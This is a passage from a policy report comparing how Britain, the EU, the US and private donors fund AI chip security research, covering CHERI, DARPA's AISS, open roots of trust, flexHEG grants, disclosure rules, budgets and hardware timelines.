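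ARIA spends much more on cutting the cost of AI computing. In the same three months, it signed two contracts for this work, worth £8.6 million in total, under its Scaling Compute programme. ARIA could ask teams in that programme to document a root of trust for each new chip, or to lend prototypes to people who test hardware by attacking it. This would cost far less if planned during the design stage than if added after the chip is built.

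### Processors and pilot lines in Europe

The European Union spends much more on chips than Britain does, but mainly to secure supply and catch up in manufacturing. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, it set aside €3.3 billion for research and pilot production and expected national governments to match it. Most of the money goes through the Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the European Commission, participating countries and industry associations. Its largest projects are pilot lines, small factories where companies can try new processes. One, led by Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, is for advanced packaging, which joins several chips in a single package. Its main purpose is manufacturing, though engineers might one day use such a line to build a tamper-sensing layer around a processor.

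The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys Europe's supercomputers and funds processors for them, is funding an AI chip through its DARE project. DARE began in 2025 with about €240 million and is developing three processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, including an AI accelerator from the Dutch company Axelera. Its goal is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A European chip could free its users from relying on Nvidia's root certificate. Some governments would value that, but the chip's European origin would not make it harder to attack.

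Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, funds hardware security more directly. Its ORSHIN project, for example, worked on trustworthy open-source hardware, but for small connected devices rather than data-centre processors.

Germany's Cyberagentur, which the defence and interior ministries founded in 2020, has a programme on computer systems that can be mathematically proven secure, from the hardware upwards. The agency often pays several teams to work on the same problem at the same time and drops the weaker ones after each phase. The programme is not about AI chips, although this funding method would suit them well and proofs for a small root of trust could carry over to them.

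None of these four programmes has AI chip security as its declared aim. But they are only examples, and Horizon Europe alone has thousands of projects, so they do not prove that Europe funds no such work. National and regional grants also count. Flemish funding, for example, supported the research on the Battering RAM attack. Europe's total is unknown, so it would be wrong to record it as zero.

The partnership model also lets applicants influence the agenda. Industry associations in the Chips Joint Undertaking help write the research plan that guides its calls, and their members can bid for the money. This works reasonably well for manufacturing, because companies know which problems hold up production, but less well for chip security, because chipmakers have little reason to propose a well-funded laboratory that looks for ways to attack their own products.

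### Asking the field or trusting a director

The British joint programme consulted the field about its problems before committing money. ARIA gave Scaling Trust to a director, Alex Obadia, and let him pursue a written thesis. Neither programme has produced results to judge its method by, so the comparison is based on their first year and the incentives each creates.

Consulting before setting a programme's scope is attractive because so much in this field is undocumented. Data-centre operators know how much slowdown their customers will tolerate and which servers could be retrofitted, but a ministry doesn't, and a university group may not. Responding also took little effort, at five pages plus annexes.

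But the people with time to write a five-page response often have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), for example, is an industry body that promotes confidential computing. It may well be right about the technology, but it can't be expected to argue for funding something else. The government also asked for high-level, unclassified answers without sensitive details, so a company that had suffered a serious attack could say little about it. A consultation with no budget attached is also easy to abandon, particularly after its lead department closes.

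A director can move faster than a committee. ARIA went from its call for proposals to seven active tool projects in under eight months. A director can also end a project without a committee's agreement and back an idea that has no customers, as flexHEG would need. Outside experts review proposals at ARIA, but the director chooses the portfolio and has to justify the choice internally.

The drawback is that subjects outside the director's interests get very little support. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme page describes Obadia as a co-founder of Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, and as keenly interested in quantum cryptography. His programme is strong on protocols, proofs and negotiation. A director with a background in smart cards might have treated the same problem as one of enclosures and keys.

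ARIA's speed and discretion have also drawn criticism. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA awarded nearly £9 million to an American AI hardware company that may no longer be trading, and £6 million to another whose British subsidiary was three weeks old when its deal began. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that its contracts with foreign organisations keep the benefits in the country. One company's failure would be weak evidence against an agency that exists to take risks. The three-week-old subsidiary is a better reason to ask how much checking a fast process allows. None of these awards is part of Scaling Trust.

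A more specific risk arises when researchers who propose an idea also help direct its funder. David Dalrymple developed the original flexHEG concept and directed Safeguarded AI, a programme that Nora Ammann has also led. Both co-wrote the study that ARIA commissioned. ARIA therefore paid for an assessment of an idea whose inventor was on its staff and among the assessors. Petrie and colleagues do discuss the proposal's limitations at length, including feasibility problems with Dalrymple's original version, and the larger budget later went to something else. But an agency deciding whether to spend £50 million on flexHEG would need an engineering review by people with no stake in the outcome.

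Scaling Trust has smaller overlaps too. Leaders of three of its seven tool projects had held discovery grants, and a researcher at Flashbots gave the workshop's talk on silicon. These overlaps could be innocent, since discovery grants exist partly to find good teams and few people work on these problems. ARIA also requires directors and reviewers to withdraw from decisions about any party with whom they have a real or apparent conflict. The rule does not cover a director's attachment to an idea, which can shape the call before anyone applies.

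For AI chips, an agency could use both methods in sequence. It would first ask operators, vendors and independent attackers about specific hardware, with a fixed budget and a published date for the first awards. A director would then choose the projects. Before the second phase, a team that had no part in the original proposal would test the hardware and publish its findings. The director could overrule that team but would have to explain why in public.

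## How do universities, companies and non-profit groups divide the work?

Most projects in this field need at least two kinds of organisation. A chip company can build a secure device, but few outsiders will trust the company's own test results. University researchers can attack the device and publish the results, though only the company can fix any flaws they find and sign the new firmware.

| Organisation | What it can do that most others cannot | What it usually lacks |
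|---|---|---|
| Universities | Publish attacks and theory with no product to protect; train engineers | Internal documents, GPUs to destroy, and staff who stay after their doctorates |
| Chip companies | Change the circuits, sign firmware and manufacture in volume | A reason to publicise their own weaknesses |
| Cloud companies | Try a method on thousands of machines doing real work | Control of the GPU's firmware |
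| Start-ups and engineering firms | Build a prototype quickly, with no existing product to fit it into | Money to test and break many copies |
| Non-profit groups | Look after a shared design that rival companies will accept | Factories and sales |
| National laboratories | Work with classified intelligence about attackers | Freedom to publish |

CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor core, is a good example of this division. Microsoft designed it, and researchers at the University of Oxford then checked mathematically that its security mechanisms do what they should. This gave Microsoft evidence from outside the company and the researchers a commercial-grade design to work on. lowRISC, a non-profit group that develops open chip designs, added the verification work to the core's public repository, where other companies and researchers can use it.

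The national laboratories' role is harder to see. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, makes chips for American nuclear weapons, so its staff already work on hardware that an intelligence service might attack, but they can publish little of what they learn.

### CHERI, from Cambridge to Morello

The protection in Microsoft's core comes from CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a publicly funded technology with an unusually well-documented history. CHERI targets memory bugs, such as when a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and an attacker sends 40. On an ordinary processor, the extra 24 bytes can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and a skilled attacker can use that to take control of the program.

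This can happen because a pointer, the number a program uses to find its data, doesn't record where the data ends. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also hold the limits of the memory block and what the program may do with it. The processor checks every access and would stop this program at byte 17. It also keeps a hidden one-bit tag on each valid capability and clears the tag if anyone overwrites the capability with ordinary data, so an attacker cannot forge one. On a 64-bit machine, capabilities take twice as much memory as ordinary pointers, and developers have to recompile their software and sometimes change it.

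For an AI system, this would help against an intruder who exploits a bug in firmware or in the program that serves a model, but not against a probe on the memory bus or a false report of a chip's location.

Researchers at Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, began the work in 2010. It spanned three DARPA programmes, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*. The University of Cambridge's *Digital security by design* reports that it took more than 150 researcher-years. The team built test processors on FPGAs, adapted widely used open-source software to run on them and wrote machine-checked proofs. It also began working with Arm, whose designs are in most phones, in 2014 (Innovate UK, 2021). But companies still had no full-speed chip to try their own software on.

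In September 2019 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced a programme called Digital Security by Design. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), members of the CHERI team, put its funding at £70 million from UKRI and £117 million from industry. The money supported Morello, a prototype processor that added CHERI to one of Arm's high-end designs. Arm planned to supply boards from 2021, and the first ones reached researchers in early 2022.

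### What Britain got for the money

By July 2025 the programme had raised another £30 million from elsewhere in government and over £238 million from private organisations, according to UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025). The government money brought the public total to about £100 million, excluding DARPA's earlier grants. The programme had finished nearly all its planned work and produced 209 publications, 54 master's and research degrees, and three kinds of test board, but no product using the technology was on sale.

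The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design, which phone makers would then adopt. UKRI no longer considers this likely in the medium term. The technology works, but an enormous amount of phone software would have to be updated, and no major supplier has asked for CHERI. The quicker route is through small processors for industrial equipment and connected devices, using the open RISC-V instruction set. The processor designer Codasip demonstrated a commercial CHERI core in 2023, and two other companies expected to offer products by early 2026.

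Nearly £132 million of the private money was "aligned" investment, which companies such as Google and Microsoft spent outside the funded projects. Some of this spending might have happened without the programme, so it is weak evidence that the programme brought in extra investment, although UKRI takes it as a sign of confidence. Four companies expect to invest another £190 million, which would bring the total to about £428 million, a little over half of the programme's £800 million target for 2027. The evaluation relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the programme or led its projects, who had reasons to describe it favourably.

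Claims about CHERI's benefits have grown too. The UK government's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) cites research by Google and Microsoft in which memory bugs make up 70 per cent of vulnerabilities. According to the evaluation, CHERI can mitigate 70 per cent of known memory vulnerabilities. If both figures are right, it can mitigate about half of all vulnerabilities (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Yet UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* says it blocks up to 70 per cent of the most common attacks. The vulnerability figures don't measure the share of attacks blocked, because many attacks begin with a stolen password.

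The new funding announced in November 2025 is meant to bring CHERI to market. Three organisations share almost £15 million for devices, and five projects share £6.1 million for tools and software. One of the three organisations, SCI Semiconductor, is combining Microsoft's newer CHERI core with Kelvin, an open machine-learning core from Google. This is the closest any British-funded work has come to a commercial AI chip, but the product is a microcontroller for critical infrastructure, with a tiny fraction of a data-centre GPU's computing power.

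Research on larger accelerators received little funding. Gardner (2020) reported that *CAPcelerate*, a Cambridge project led by Tim Jones, set out to extend CHERI's ideas to accelerators. It was one of nine academic projects that shared £10 million over four years, according to ITPro's *UK gov awards £10 million to cutting-edge security-by-design projects*. That averages £1.1 million per project. In another competition, with £1.5 million available, the company Oxon.Tech won £77,706 to adapt small AI programs to Morello, according to Innovate UK's *Results of Competition* (2021).

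CHERI's experience suggests that a programme to redesign AI chips should recruit the companies that control the software before paying for a prototype. Adoption may be easier in data centres than in phones in one respect, since a few very large buyers could ask for the change together. But Nvidia controls both its GPUs and much of the software they need, so without its agreement even a successful prototype might never be used outside the laboratory.

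### AISS and the design-tool companies

DARPA tried to shorten this path by putting commercial companies in the research teams from the start. Its Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) programme was meant to help engineers add protection while designing a chip. They would state how much extra power, area and delay they could accept, and software would help fit suitable defences into the circuits. DARPA aimed to cut the time needed to turn a chip's overall plan into a detailed, protected logic design from one year to one week (DARPA, 2020).

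Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, led one team. Its partners were Arm, Boeing, UltraSoC, the University of Florida, Texas A&M University and the University of California, San Diego. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman led the other team, which included IBM. Both teams would use an Arm-based "security engine" to resist attacks such as reverse engineering, according to AIwire's *DARPA Moves to Secure Chip Designs* (2020). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Six companies and five universities pursue built-in trusted cyber security* put the project's value at about $75 million. This would average about $1.7 million a year for each of the 11 participants over the programme's four years, the length given by Synopsys (2020).

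University groups could devise attacks and defences, and Boeing offered a realistic system to test them on. Synopsys mattered most for adoption, because a method built into its software can reach many chip companies at once. CHERI had no equivalent partner, since each software supplier has to decide separately whether to support it. But Synopsys's tools are proprietary, so outsiders may be unable to inspect the method or use it elsewhere.

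The 2020 announcements describe AISS's goals but don't show whether it met them, so this report treats its effect on products as unknown. Comparing it with CHERI would require knowing how long the finished tools take on a real design, how well the resulting design withstands attack, and which commercial chips were designed with the tools.

### Open roots of trust from industry

Two other projects got further with companies in charge. In 2019, Google and its partners announced OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust. lowRISC managed the work, and the first commercial chips followed in early 2024. Caliptra, a block that companies can build into their own data-centre processors, began in 2022 with AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Version 1.0 of the design appeared in 2024.

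Chip companies usually guard their designs, but a root of trust is a good one to share. Every large processor needs one, few customers choose a processor because of it, and a mistake in its permanent code is very expensive. Companies that share the design can also split the cost of checking it. The large cloud companies had another reason to help, because they buy chips from several vendors and want to check them all in the same way.

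Outsiders can examine an open design in ways that are not possible with Nvidia's H100. For example, IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes using information flow tracking, which follows secret data through a circuit to find where it could leak. But Nvidia's part in Caliptra does not make the rest of its GPU designs open.

Caliptra's founders combined methods that engineers already understood, whereas CHERI changes how every program uses memory, so Caliptra's two years and CHERI's fifteen are not a fair comparison of industry with universities. The division of work is also less strict than it looks, since one of the British awards of 2025 pays lowRISC to improve a CHERI processor core and integrate it into platforms such as OpenTitan. Public money is more likely to add something in that kind of work, or in research on attacks and proofs, than in a third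 open root of trust that repeats what companies have already paid for.

### Private donors and flexHEG

Companies have shown much less interest in hardware that restricts its owner, for the economic reasons discussed earlier. Private donors have paid for some of the first prototypes. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, set out the flexHEG idea in August 2024. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, ran a funding round for flexHEG research.

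The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants totalling $4.1 million, which are shown in the table, but warns that some might not go ahead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

| Recipient | Recommended |
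|---|---|
| Earendil, for security layers and standards | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, a Canadian AI institute | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

The three companies, Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec, received 74 per cent of the total. All of Tallinn's money went to them, while all of the Future of Life Institute's went to universities and non-profit groups. Most grants were for general support, so the table shows who received money more clearly than what they had to build.

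Longterm Wiki, which compiles data on grants, also lists a $500,000 grant from Tallinn to Saturn Data in 2024 to build flexHEG prototypes. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $598,000 for TamperSec, $1,174,000 for a project called Trustless TEE and $338,000 for Ulyssean, which works on AI verification and security tools. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn in funding all three.

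These sums are useful for a first prototype but small for the testing that should follow. TamperSec's two recommended grants total about $1.06 million, less than the $1.5 million price of 50 GPUs for destructive testing, and that price doesn't include pay for the engineers who would break into them.

In June 2025, Longview Philanthropy stopped accepting new applicants to its own call for $2–10 million of research. It expected that large chipmakers might eventually build any mechanism that goes into wide use, so it asked applicants to explain what an outsider could add. A small team might sell a working component to chipmakers, prove that an idea is feasible, answer a specific engineering question or write the software protocols. Designs had to suit leading Nvidia GPUs and be ready within one to five years.

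Longview was also unusually clear about which attackers it meant to stop. It focused on covert ones, because it expects an openly hostile state to succeed and thinks ordinary companies don't need special hardware to keep them honest. This makes the engineering more realistic, but it leaves out the attacker that many treaty supporters worry about most.

Both funders prefer designs that protect privacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants mechanisms that several parties can trust without exposing private information. Longview prioritizes checks that run locally or spread control among several parties, and protection against side channels. Foresight Institute also seeks privacy-preserving tools for AI auditing in its *Request for Proposals*, along with isolated computing environments that can attest to their hardware. This preference partly answers the back-door objection but makes the engineering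 harder, because officials who receive less information must trust the device more.

Private donors can move quickly. Longview asked for an initial statement of at most 300 words and aimed to decide on full applications within three months. Private donors also have to explain less to the public. Longview sends the reports on its private funds directly to donors, so although the call's planned budget is public, it doesn't show how much Longview actually spent.

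The field is also so small that the same donors often fund both engineers and advocates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $475,000 in 2026 for IAPS, Aarne's institution when he helped write the flexHEG report, and $772,000 in 2025 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks. This is not improper, but a government agency should not treat agreement among these groups as several independent opinions.

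### Chips and documents

University researchers need chips they can alter and documentation for them. A rented GPU may come with neither, and the University of Toronto group could not even turn on error correction on some of its cards.

Digital Security by Design provided access to hardware by making boards to lend. Its technology access programme worked with 51 small and medium-sized companies, according to Digital Catapult's *Digital Security by Design programme case study*. It gave them Morello boards and technical advice, and paid £15,000 to each company that qualified. The scheme was popular, but the wider programme missed its target of 200 companies assessing the board positively.

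Lending worked because Arm had made Morello for research and the team published its specifications. A similar scheme for GPUs would need Nvidia or AMD to supply cards with debugging enabled, along with manuals they now keep secret. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes neutral verification authorities and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. Such an authority could compare a chip with its confidential design files and publish only the result. This would help buyers more than university researchers, who still would not see the files.

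Academic research on attacks can also have very little funding. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium chose two university projects from 35 proposals and gave each $45,500. One, at Durham University, will study how GPUs leak information when they serve language models in confidential mode. If the team bought one GPU for $30,000, it would have $15,500 left.

### Ownership and disclosure

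A company that brings its own designs to a joint project fears losing control of them, while a university wants to publish. If the partners wait until the end to agree on ownership and publication, they can be left unable to use a good result because nobody knows who may license it.

The two AISS teams settled part of the division of work in advance. Under an agreement between Synopsys and Northrop Grumman, its counterpart on the other team, Synopsys contributed tools and circuit designs and Northrop Grumman provided a system for managing chips throughout their lives. Such an agreement lets competitors work together but gives the public no rights. A neutral host such as lowRISC, or a grant condition like ARIA's open-source rule, is better for work that outsiders should be able to check. Longview also strongly preferred open results, but it was willing to fund companies with a credible plan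 to sell to chipmakers, without taking equity in them.

Disputes over disclosure are more heated, and are mostly about how long researchers should wait before they publish a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they do, it usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update.

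Hardware flaws often need a longer delay before publication. Researchers reported the Spectre and Meltdown flaws to processor companies in mid-2017 and published them in January 2018, after operating system makers had prepared changes. A funder could allow six months for a flaw in a chip and require publication afterwards, with longer delays only for a stated reason. The grant should contain this rule before the vendor hands over any confidential documents, because a non-disclosure agreement could otherwise let the vendor block publication. Longview required people who attack new devices to work closely with the developers, which saves months of guesswork but makes a written right to publish even more important.

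### Clearances and foreign researchers

Bordeaux, DARPA's suspended top-secret programme, barred foreign participants. DARPA also funded CHERI, but three of that project's four principal investigators in 2019 were at Cambridge, and the team published its designs. An agency can keep most research open, as with CHERI, and give only the sensitive part, such as a test against a secret attack method, to cleared staff at a national laboratory. The drawback is that the open team may learn that its device failed without learning why.

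Foreign students face restrictions on unclassified work too. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export to the student's country, even if the student never leaves the laboratory. Results that a university intends to publish are generally exempt, but a chip company's confidential manual may not be. A laboratory that accepts such manuals may therefore have to exclude some foreign students from the project.

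Open designs avoid much of this problem, and the CHERI team's students could use published specifications whatever their nationality. Britain has also tried vetting foreign postgraduates from many countries before they start research in certain sensitive subjects. This delays some students and turns others away, but officials assess each person and project separately instead of excluding all foreigners.

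### When a grant stops

In 2025 a federal stop-work order froze Sarah Kreps's research at Cornell University on vulnerabilities in the American chip supply chain. IEEE Spectrum's *Funding Cuts Jeopardize U.S. Chip Supply Chain Study* reports that the Department of Defense had cut more than $580 million of funding, including $360 million in grants. *Grant Uncertainty Continues to Impact Research at Princeton* (Bonette, 2025) reports that Kaushik Sengupta received a stop-work order three weeks after Princeton announced his project to design better radio chips. The project was to last two and a half years and cost nearly $10 million.

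Stopping a grant does lasting damage because grants usually pay for people as well as equipment. Professors often use them to cover graduate students' salaries, tuition and healthcare, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *The Patients Are the Ones That Suffer the Most* (2025). Teaching jobs can support only some of those students, and many international students rely on research work for income. A chip project can also miss its slot in a factory's schedule and lose months, even if the funding returns quickly.

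Britain kept Digital Security by Design going through a comparable disruption. When the pandemic began, the programme's managers agreed a nine-month delay and a new timetable instead of cancelling projects, and they later gave one academic team extra time to finish. Extra time offers little protection when a new government no longer wants the research, so a university may need reserves to keep students employed while it appeals or looks for another funder.

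The American semiconductor programme still needs a stable timetable. In August 2026 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department produce dated plans within a year for its research centre, its packaging programme and its advisory committee, and the department agreed. Those plans would help a university decide whether it can safely hire a doctoral student for the next five years, though they would not restore the cancelled grants.

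## Which problems should public money take first?

Published proposals for AI chip security research disagree about what to fund first, mainly because their authors worry about different attackers. Some want to stop spies from copying models. Others want to find smuggled chips, or to let rival governments check each other's promises about AI.

| Proposal | First problem | Funder named | Budget | Duration | End point |
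|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, hardware verification | Proving how someone used an AI chip | A DARPA-style programme or an FRO | About $30m | 3 years | Prototype at TRL 5–6 |
| IFP, August 2026, verification | Checking agreements on automated AI research | A public-private consortium, DARPA and NSF | No total | None stated | A fully verifiable data centre |
| IFP, August 2026, secure cluster | Theft of model weights | Defence and intelligence agencies | $37–50m for a pilot, $277–345m at full scale | None stated | A government cluster that resists state-backed thieves |
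| CNAS, 2024 | Enforcing export controls | DARPA, NIST and two chip research networks | None stated | None stated | Mechanisms ready for industry, with standards |
| Petrie and colleagues, 2025 | Checking international agreements | Governments, no agency named | None stated | Several years | FlexHEG ready for production |
| Ansari, 2026 | Metering computation and proving training runs | None | None stated | 1.5–4 years, then 4 of deployment | Enough equipped chips for a treaty |
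| UK joint programme, 2026 | Theft and sabotage of AI systems | UK government | None published | None published | Technical pilots |

The secure cluster costs are RAND's estimates. The table omits CSET's 2026 study of location checks because the study makes a recommendation about enforcement and does not provide a research budget.

These proposals are less independent than they look, and a funder should treat the American ones as variations on one body of opinion. Tim Fist and Tao Burga, who wrote CNAS's paper with a third author, also held positions at IFP, and IFP's hardware plan draws on its author's work on flexHEG.

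CNAS wanted several agencies to handle the work in turn. DARPA would take the riskiest early projects, and the Microelectronics Commons, a Defence Department network that helps chip prototypes reach production, would build early versions. The National Semiconductor Technology Center would then support them until industry took over. The centre's role has been in doubt since the Commerce Department cancelled its operator's award.

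IFP's newer report gives the coordinating role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would lead a consortium with industry. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, but that would pay for all its work on AI, and the share for chips is unknown.

### Is $30 million enough?

IFP does not break down its $30 million, so the budget below is illustrative. It assumes that one team adds a guarantee processor and an enclosure to existing GPUs.

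| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 25 staff at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, for three years | $22.5m |
| Three runs of a small test chip on an older manufacturing process | $1m |
| One rack of current GPUs | $3m |
| 50 single GPUs to destroy | $1.5m |
| An outside attack team | $2m |
| Total | $30m |

The test-chip figure is the least certain, because foundries rarely publish their prices. A few hundred thousand dollars per run is a reasonable assumption, because a small processor does not need the latest manufacturing process and several customers can share one set of masks (the patterns used to print the circuits). On a leading process, a full set of masks alone can cost tens of millions of dollars, and designing a new data-centre GPU costs hundreds of millions or more.

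The $30 million is therefore a plausible budget for an add-on device, though it leaves nothing for delays. It is not a plausible budget for a new AI chip, but IFP does not propose to make one.

IFP treats a DARPA-style programme and a focused research organisation as alternatives. A budget of $30 million is too small for a DARPA-style contest between teams, so one integrated team is the better choice. Three teams would get $10 million each, enough for about eight people and very little hardware. AISS, DARPA's earlier programme on secure chip design, had two teams and a reported value of about $75 million.

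Hardware costs could also strain the budget. IFP says in a later report that an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a contest in which teams run clusters of under 1 megawatt, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. One megawatt can power roughly 700 H100s, which would cost $21 million at $30,000 each. IFP hopes AI companies will donate the equipment. A funder should get written commitments from them before it hires anyone.

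Specialists may be even scarcer than GPUs. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A team of 25 would need half of them, unless it recruited engineers from fields such as smart cards and payment terminals.

The plan's scope is too wide for its budget. IFP lists seven uses, from private safety tests of models to export control. A contract should name one or two claims that the prototype has to prove under attack.

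### Protecting models from theft

IFP calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company and says that well-resourced states can already steal them. The loss would be greatest if a model could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to build better models. Security research is also useful whatever happens to export rules or treaties. CNAS points out that a chip used to protect a model from spies needs many of the same defences as a chip used to report accurately on its owner.

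But customers already pay for solutions to this problem, as the market for confidential computing shows. Better chips also can't stop distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a stronger model's answers, because those answers leave the data centre legitimately. IFP cites an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead over China, which it puts at about eight months now.

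A stolen capability also loses value over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how a capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it. Protection that delays a thief for a year or two may therefore be worth funding, even if it eventually fails.

Public money for AI chip security is best spent on what buyers will not fund, such as published attack tests. If the government needs a secure cluster for its own work, it should buy one. RAND's pilot would cost $37–50 million, more than IFP's whole research plan.

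### Enforcing export controls

The argument for starting with smuggling is its scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, through 2025, smugglers took chips to China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that the known diversion is insignificant. CNAS (2026) adds that the chip shortage makes the problem more urgent, because diverted chips come out of scarce supplies.

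Location checks are relatively cheap. A network of landmark servers would cost $12.5 million a year at the top of IAPS's range, about the price of 417 GPUs at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's low estimate of the number of smuggled chips is nearly 700 times that, although it covers several years.

The main objection is that smuggling is only one route. IFP lists three others: sales that Washington approved, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese front companies, and legal rental from foreign cloud companies. The White House says Kimi K3, which it considers the best Chinese model, was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. A location check would have correctly placed those chips in Thailand. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, arguing that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

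Enforcement may deserve to be the top policy priority without needing the largest research budget. Most of the remaining uncertainty about location checks concerns dishonest owners, and one well-designed field trial could reduce it.

### Preparing to verify agreements

IFP built its August report around "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it, and Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures a few days later at 1,324. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it.

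The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That request does not mention chips, and neither does a passage quoted by Reece (2026) about having "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. "Pacing" could also mean purely domestic rules, since AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers reach a given level of capability, either in one country or internationally. An agency therefore should not cite the statement as a request for chip research.

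IFP makes the connection to chips, arguing that without better technology, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or shut data centres down. An agreement to limit one dangerous activity would then also stop useful work. IFP cites the precedent of Project Vela, which the Pentagon's research agency ran to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban.

Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to work out when such an agreement would hold. Countries would keep to it under three conditions:

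- others detect cheating early enough to hold the cheat's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent;
- an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe;
- leaders value victory at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation can combine these numbers by valuing the agreement at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning from 75 to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.81. The inputs are guesses about how leaders would think, but the result suggests that imperfect verification can still deter cheating if it is quick.

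This work has the weakest commercial demand, because making chips easier for a rival state to inspect does not help sell them. It also has the greatest risk of never being used. Petrie and colleagues accept that governments may not reach an agreement, or may trust each other enough to rely on simpler methods. Developers may also move away from large data centres. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the method is improving.

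A funder does not have to choose between enforcement and treaties at the start. IAPS suggests using export checks to test methods that a later agreement could adopt.

### When the hardware would arrive

A three-year programme that began in January 2027 would end in December 2029. A new chip architecture would take another two to three years, so the first chips with the design would reach data centres in 2032 or 2033. Unprotected chips would remain in use at the frontier for longer. Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that protected chips would displace them between late 2033 and late 2037 if a manufacturer started work in January 2030.

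| Route | What it could provide | Arrival in data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware for existing chips | Location checks and better attestation | 2027–2028 |
| Seals and cameras | Evidence that somebody opened a machine | 2028–2029 |
| Add-on card and enclosure | Signed records and a response to tampering | 2030–2031 |
| New AI chip | The same functions, harder to remove | First chips in 2032–2033 |

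The first date relies on IAPS's best-case estimate of six months for location firmware. The dates for cameras and add-on devices are judgements. Petrie and colleagues describe one possible shortcut, a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Owners could install it without waiting for a new GPU, but it might also be easier for them to bypass.

If the leading chipmaking countries lose their leverage by about 2032, Ansari's pessimistic date, the first new chips will arrive just as it becomes too late to require them. A chipmaker could save perhaps a year by starting its design before the research ends, but it would risk building in a flaw that the attack team had not yet found.

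### Open or classified research?

IFP wants the work done in the open, so that outsiders can test the design and come to trust it. For devices that rival states would share, Petrie and colleagues also want each side to review the other's documents and source code, then take sample components apart to check that they match.

The best argument for secrecy is that it would give researchers access to the expertise of intelligence agencies, which CNAS wants government research to use. An open enclosure design could also help China protect its own data centres from American intelligence. IFP recommends both an open design and American monitoring of those data centres, and these two recommendations may conflict.

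Secrecy also creates a conflict of interest. An agency that finds a flaw in a widely used chip may prefer to exploit it rather than have the vendor fix it. A foreign government would have good reason to suspect this, even if it never happened.

The right balance between open and classified work depends on who has to trust the result. For public programmes, the sensible default is an open design and a separate classified team that attacks the device. After the vendor has had time to fix any flaw, that team should at least publish whether the device failed and roughly what the attack cost.

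### A mandate now, or research first?

Supporters of an immediate mandate say location checks are ready enough. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points to the demonstration on H100s and calls the Chip Security Act a practical solution. According to AI Frontiers, even an attempt to defeat the check can give officials a reason to investigate, because an owner who delays a chip's replies produces a suspiciously large area of possible locations. Unlike a grant, a mandate also creates customers.

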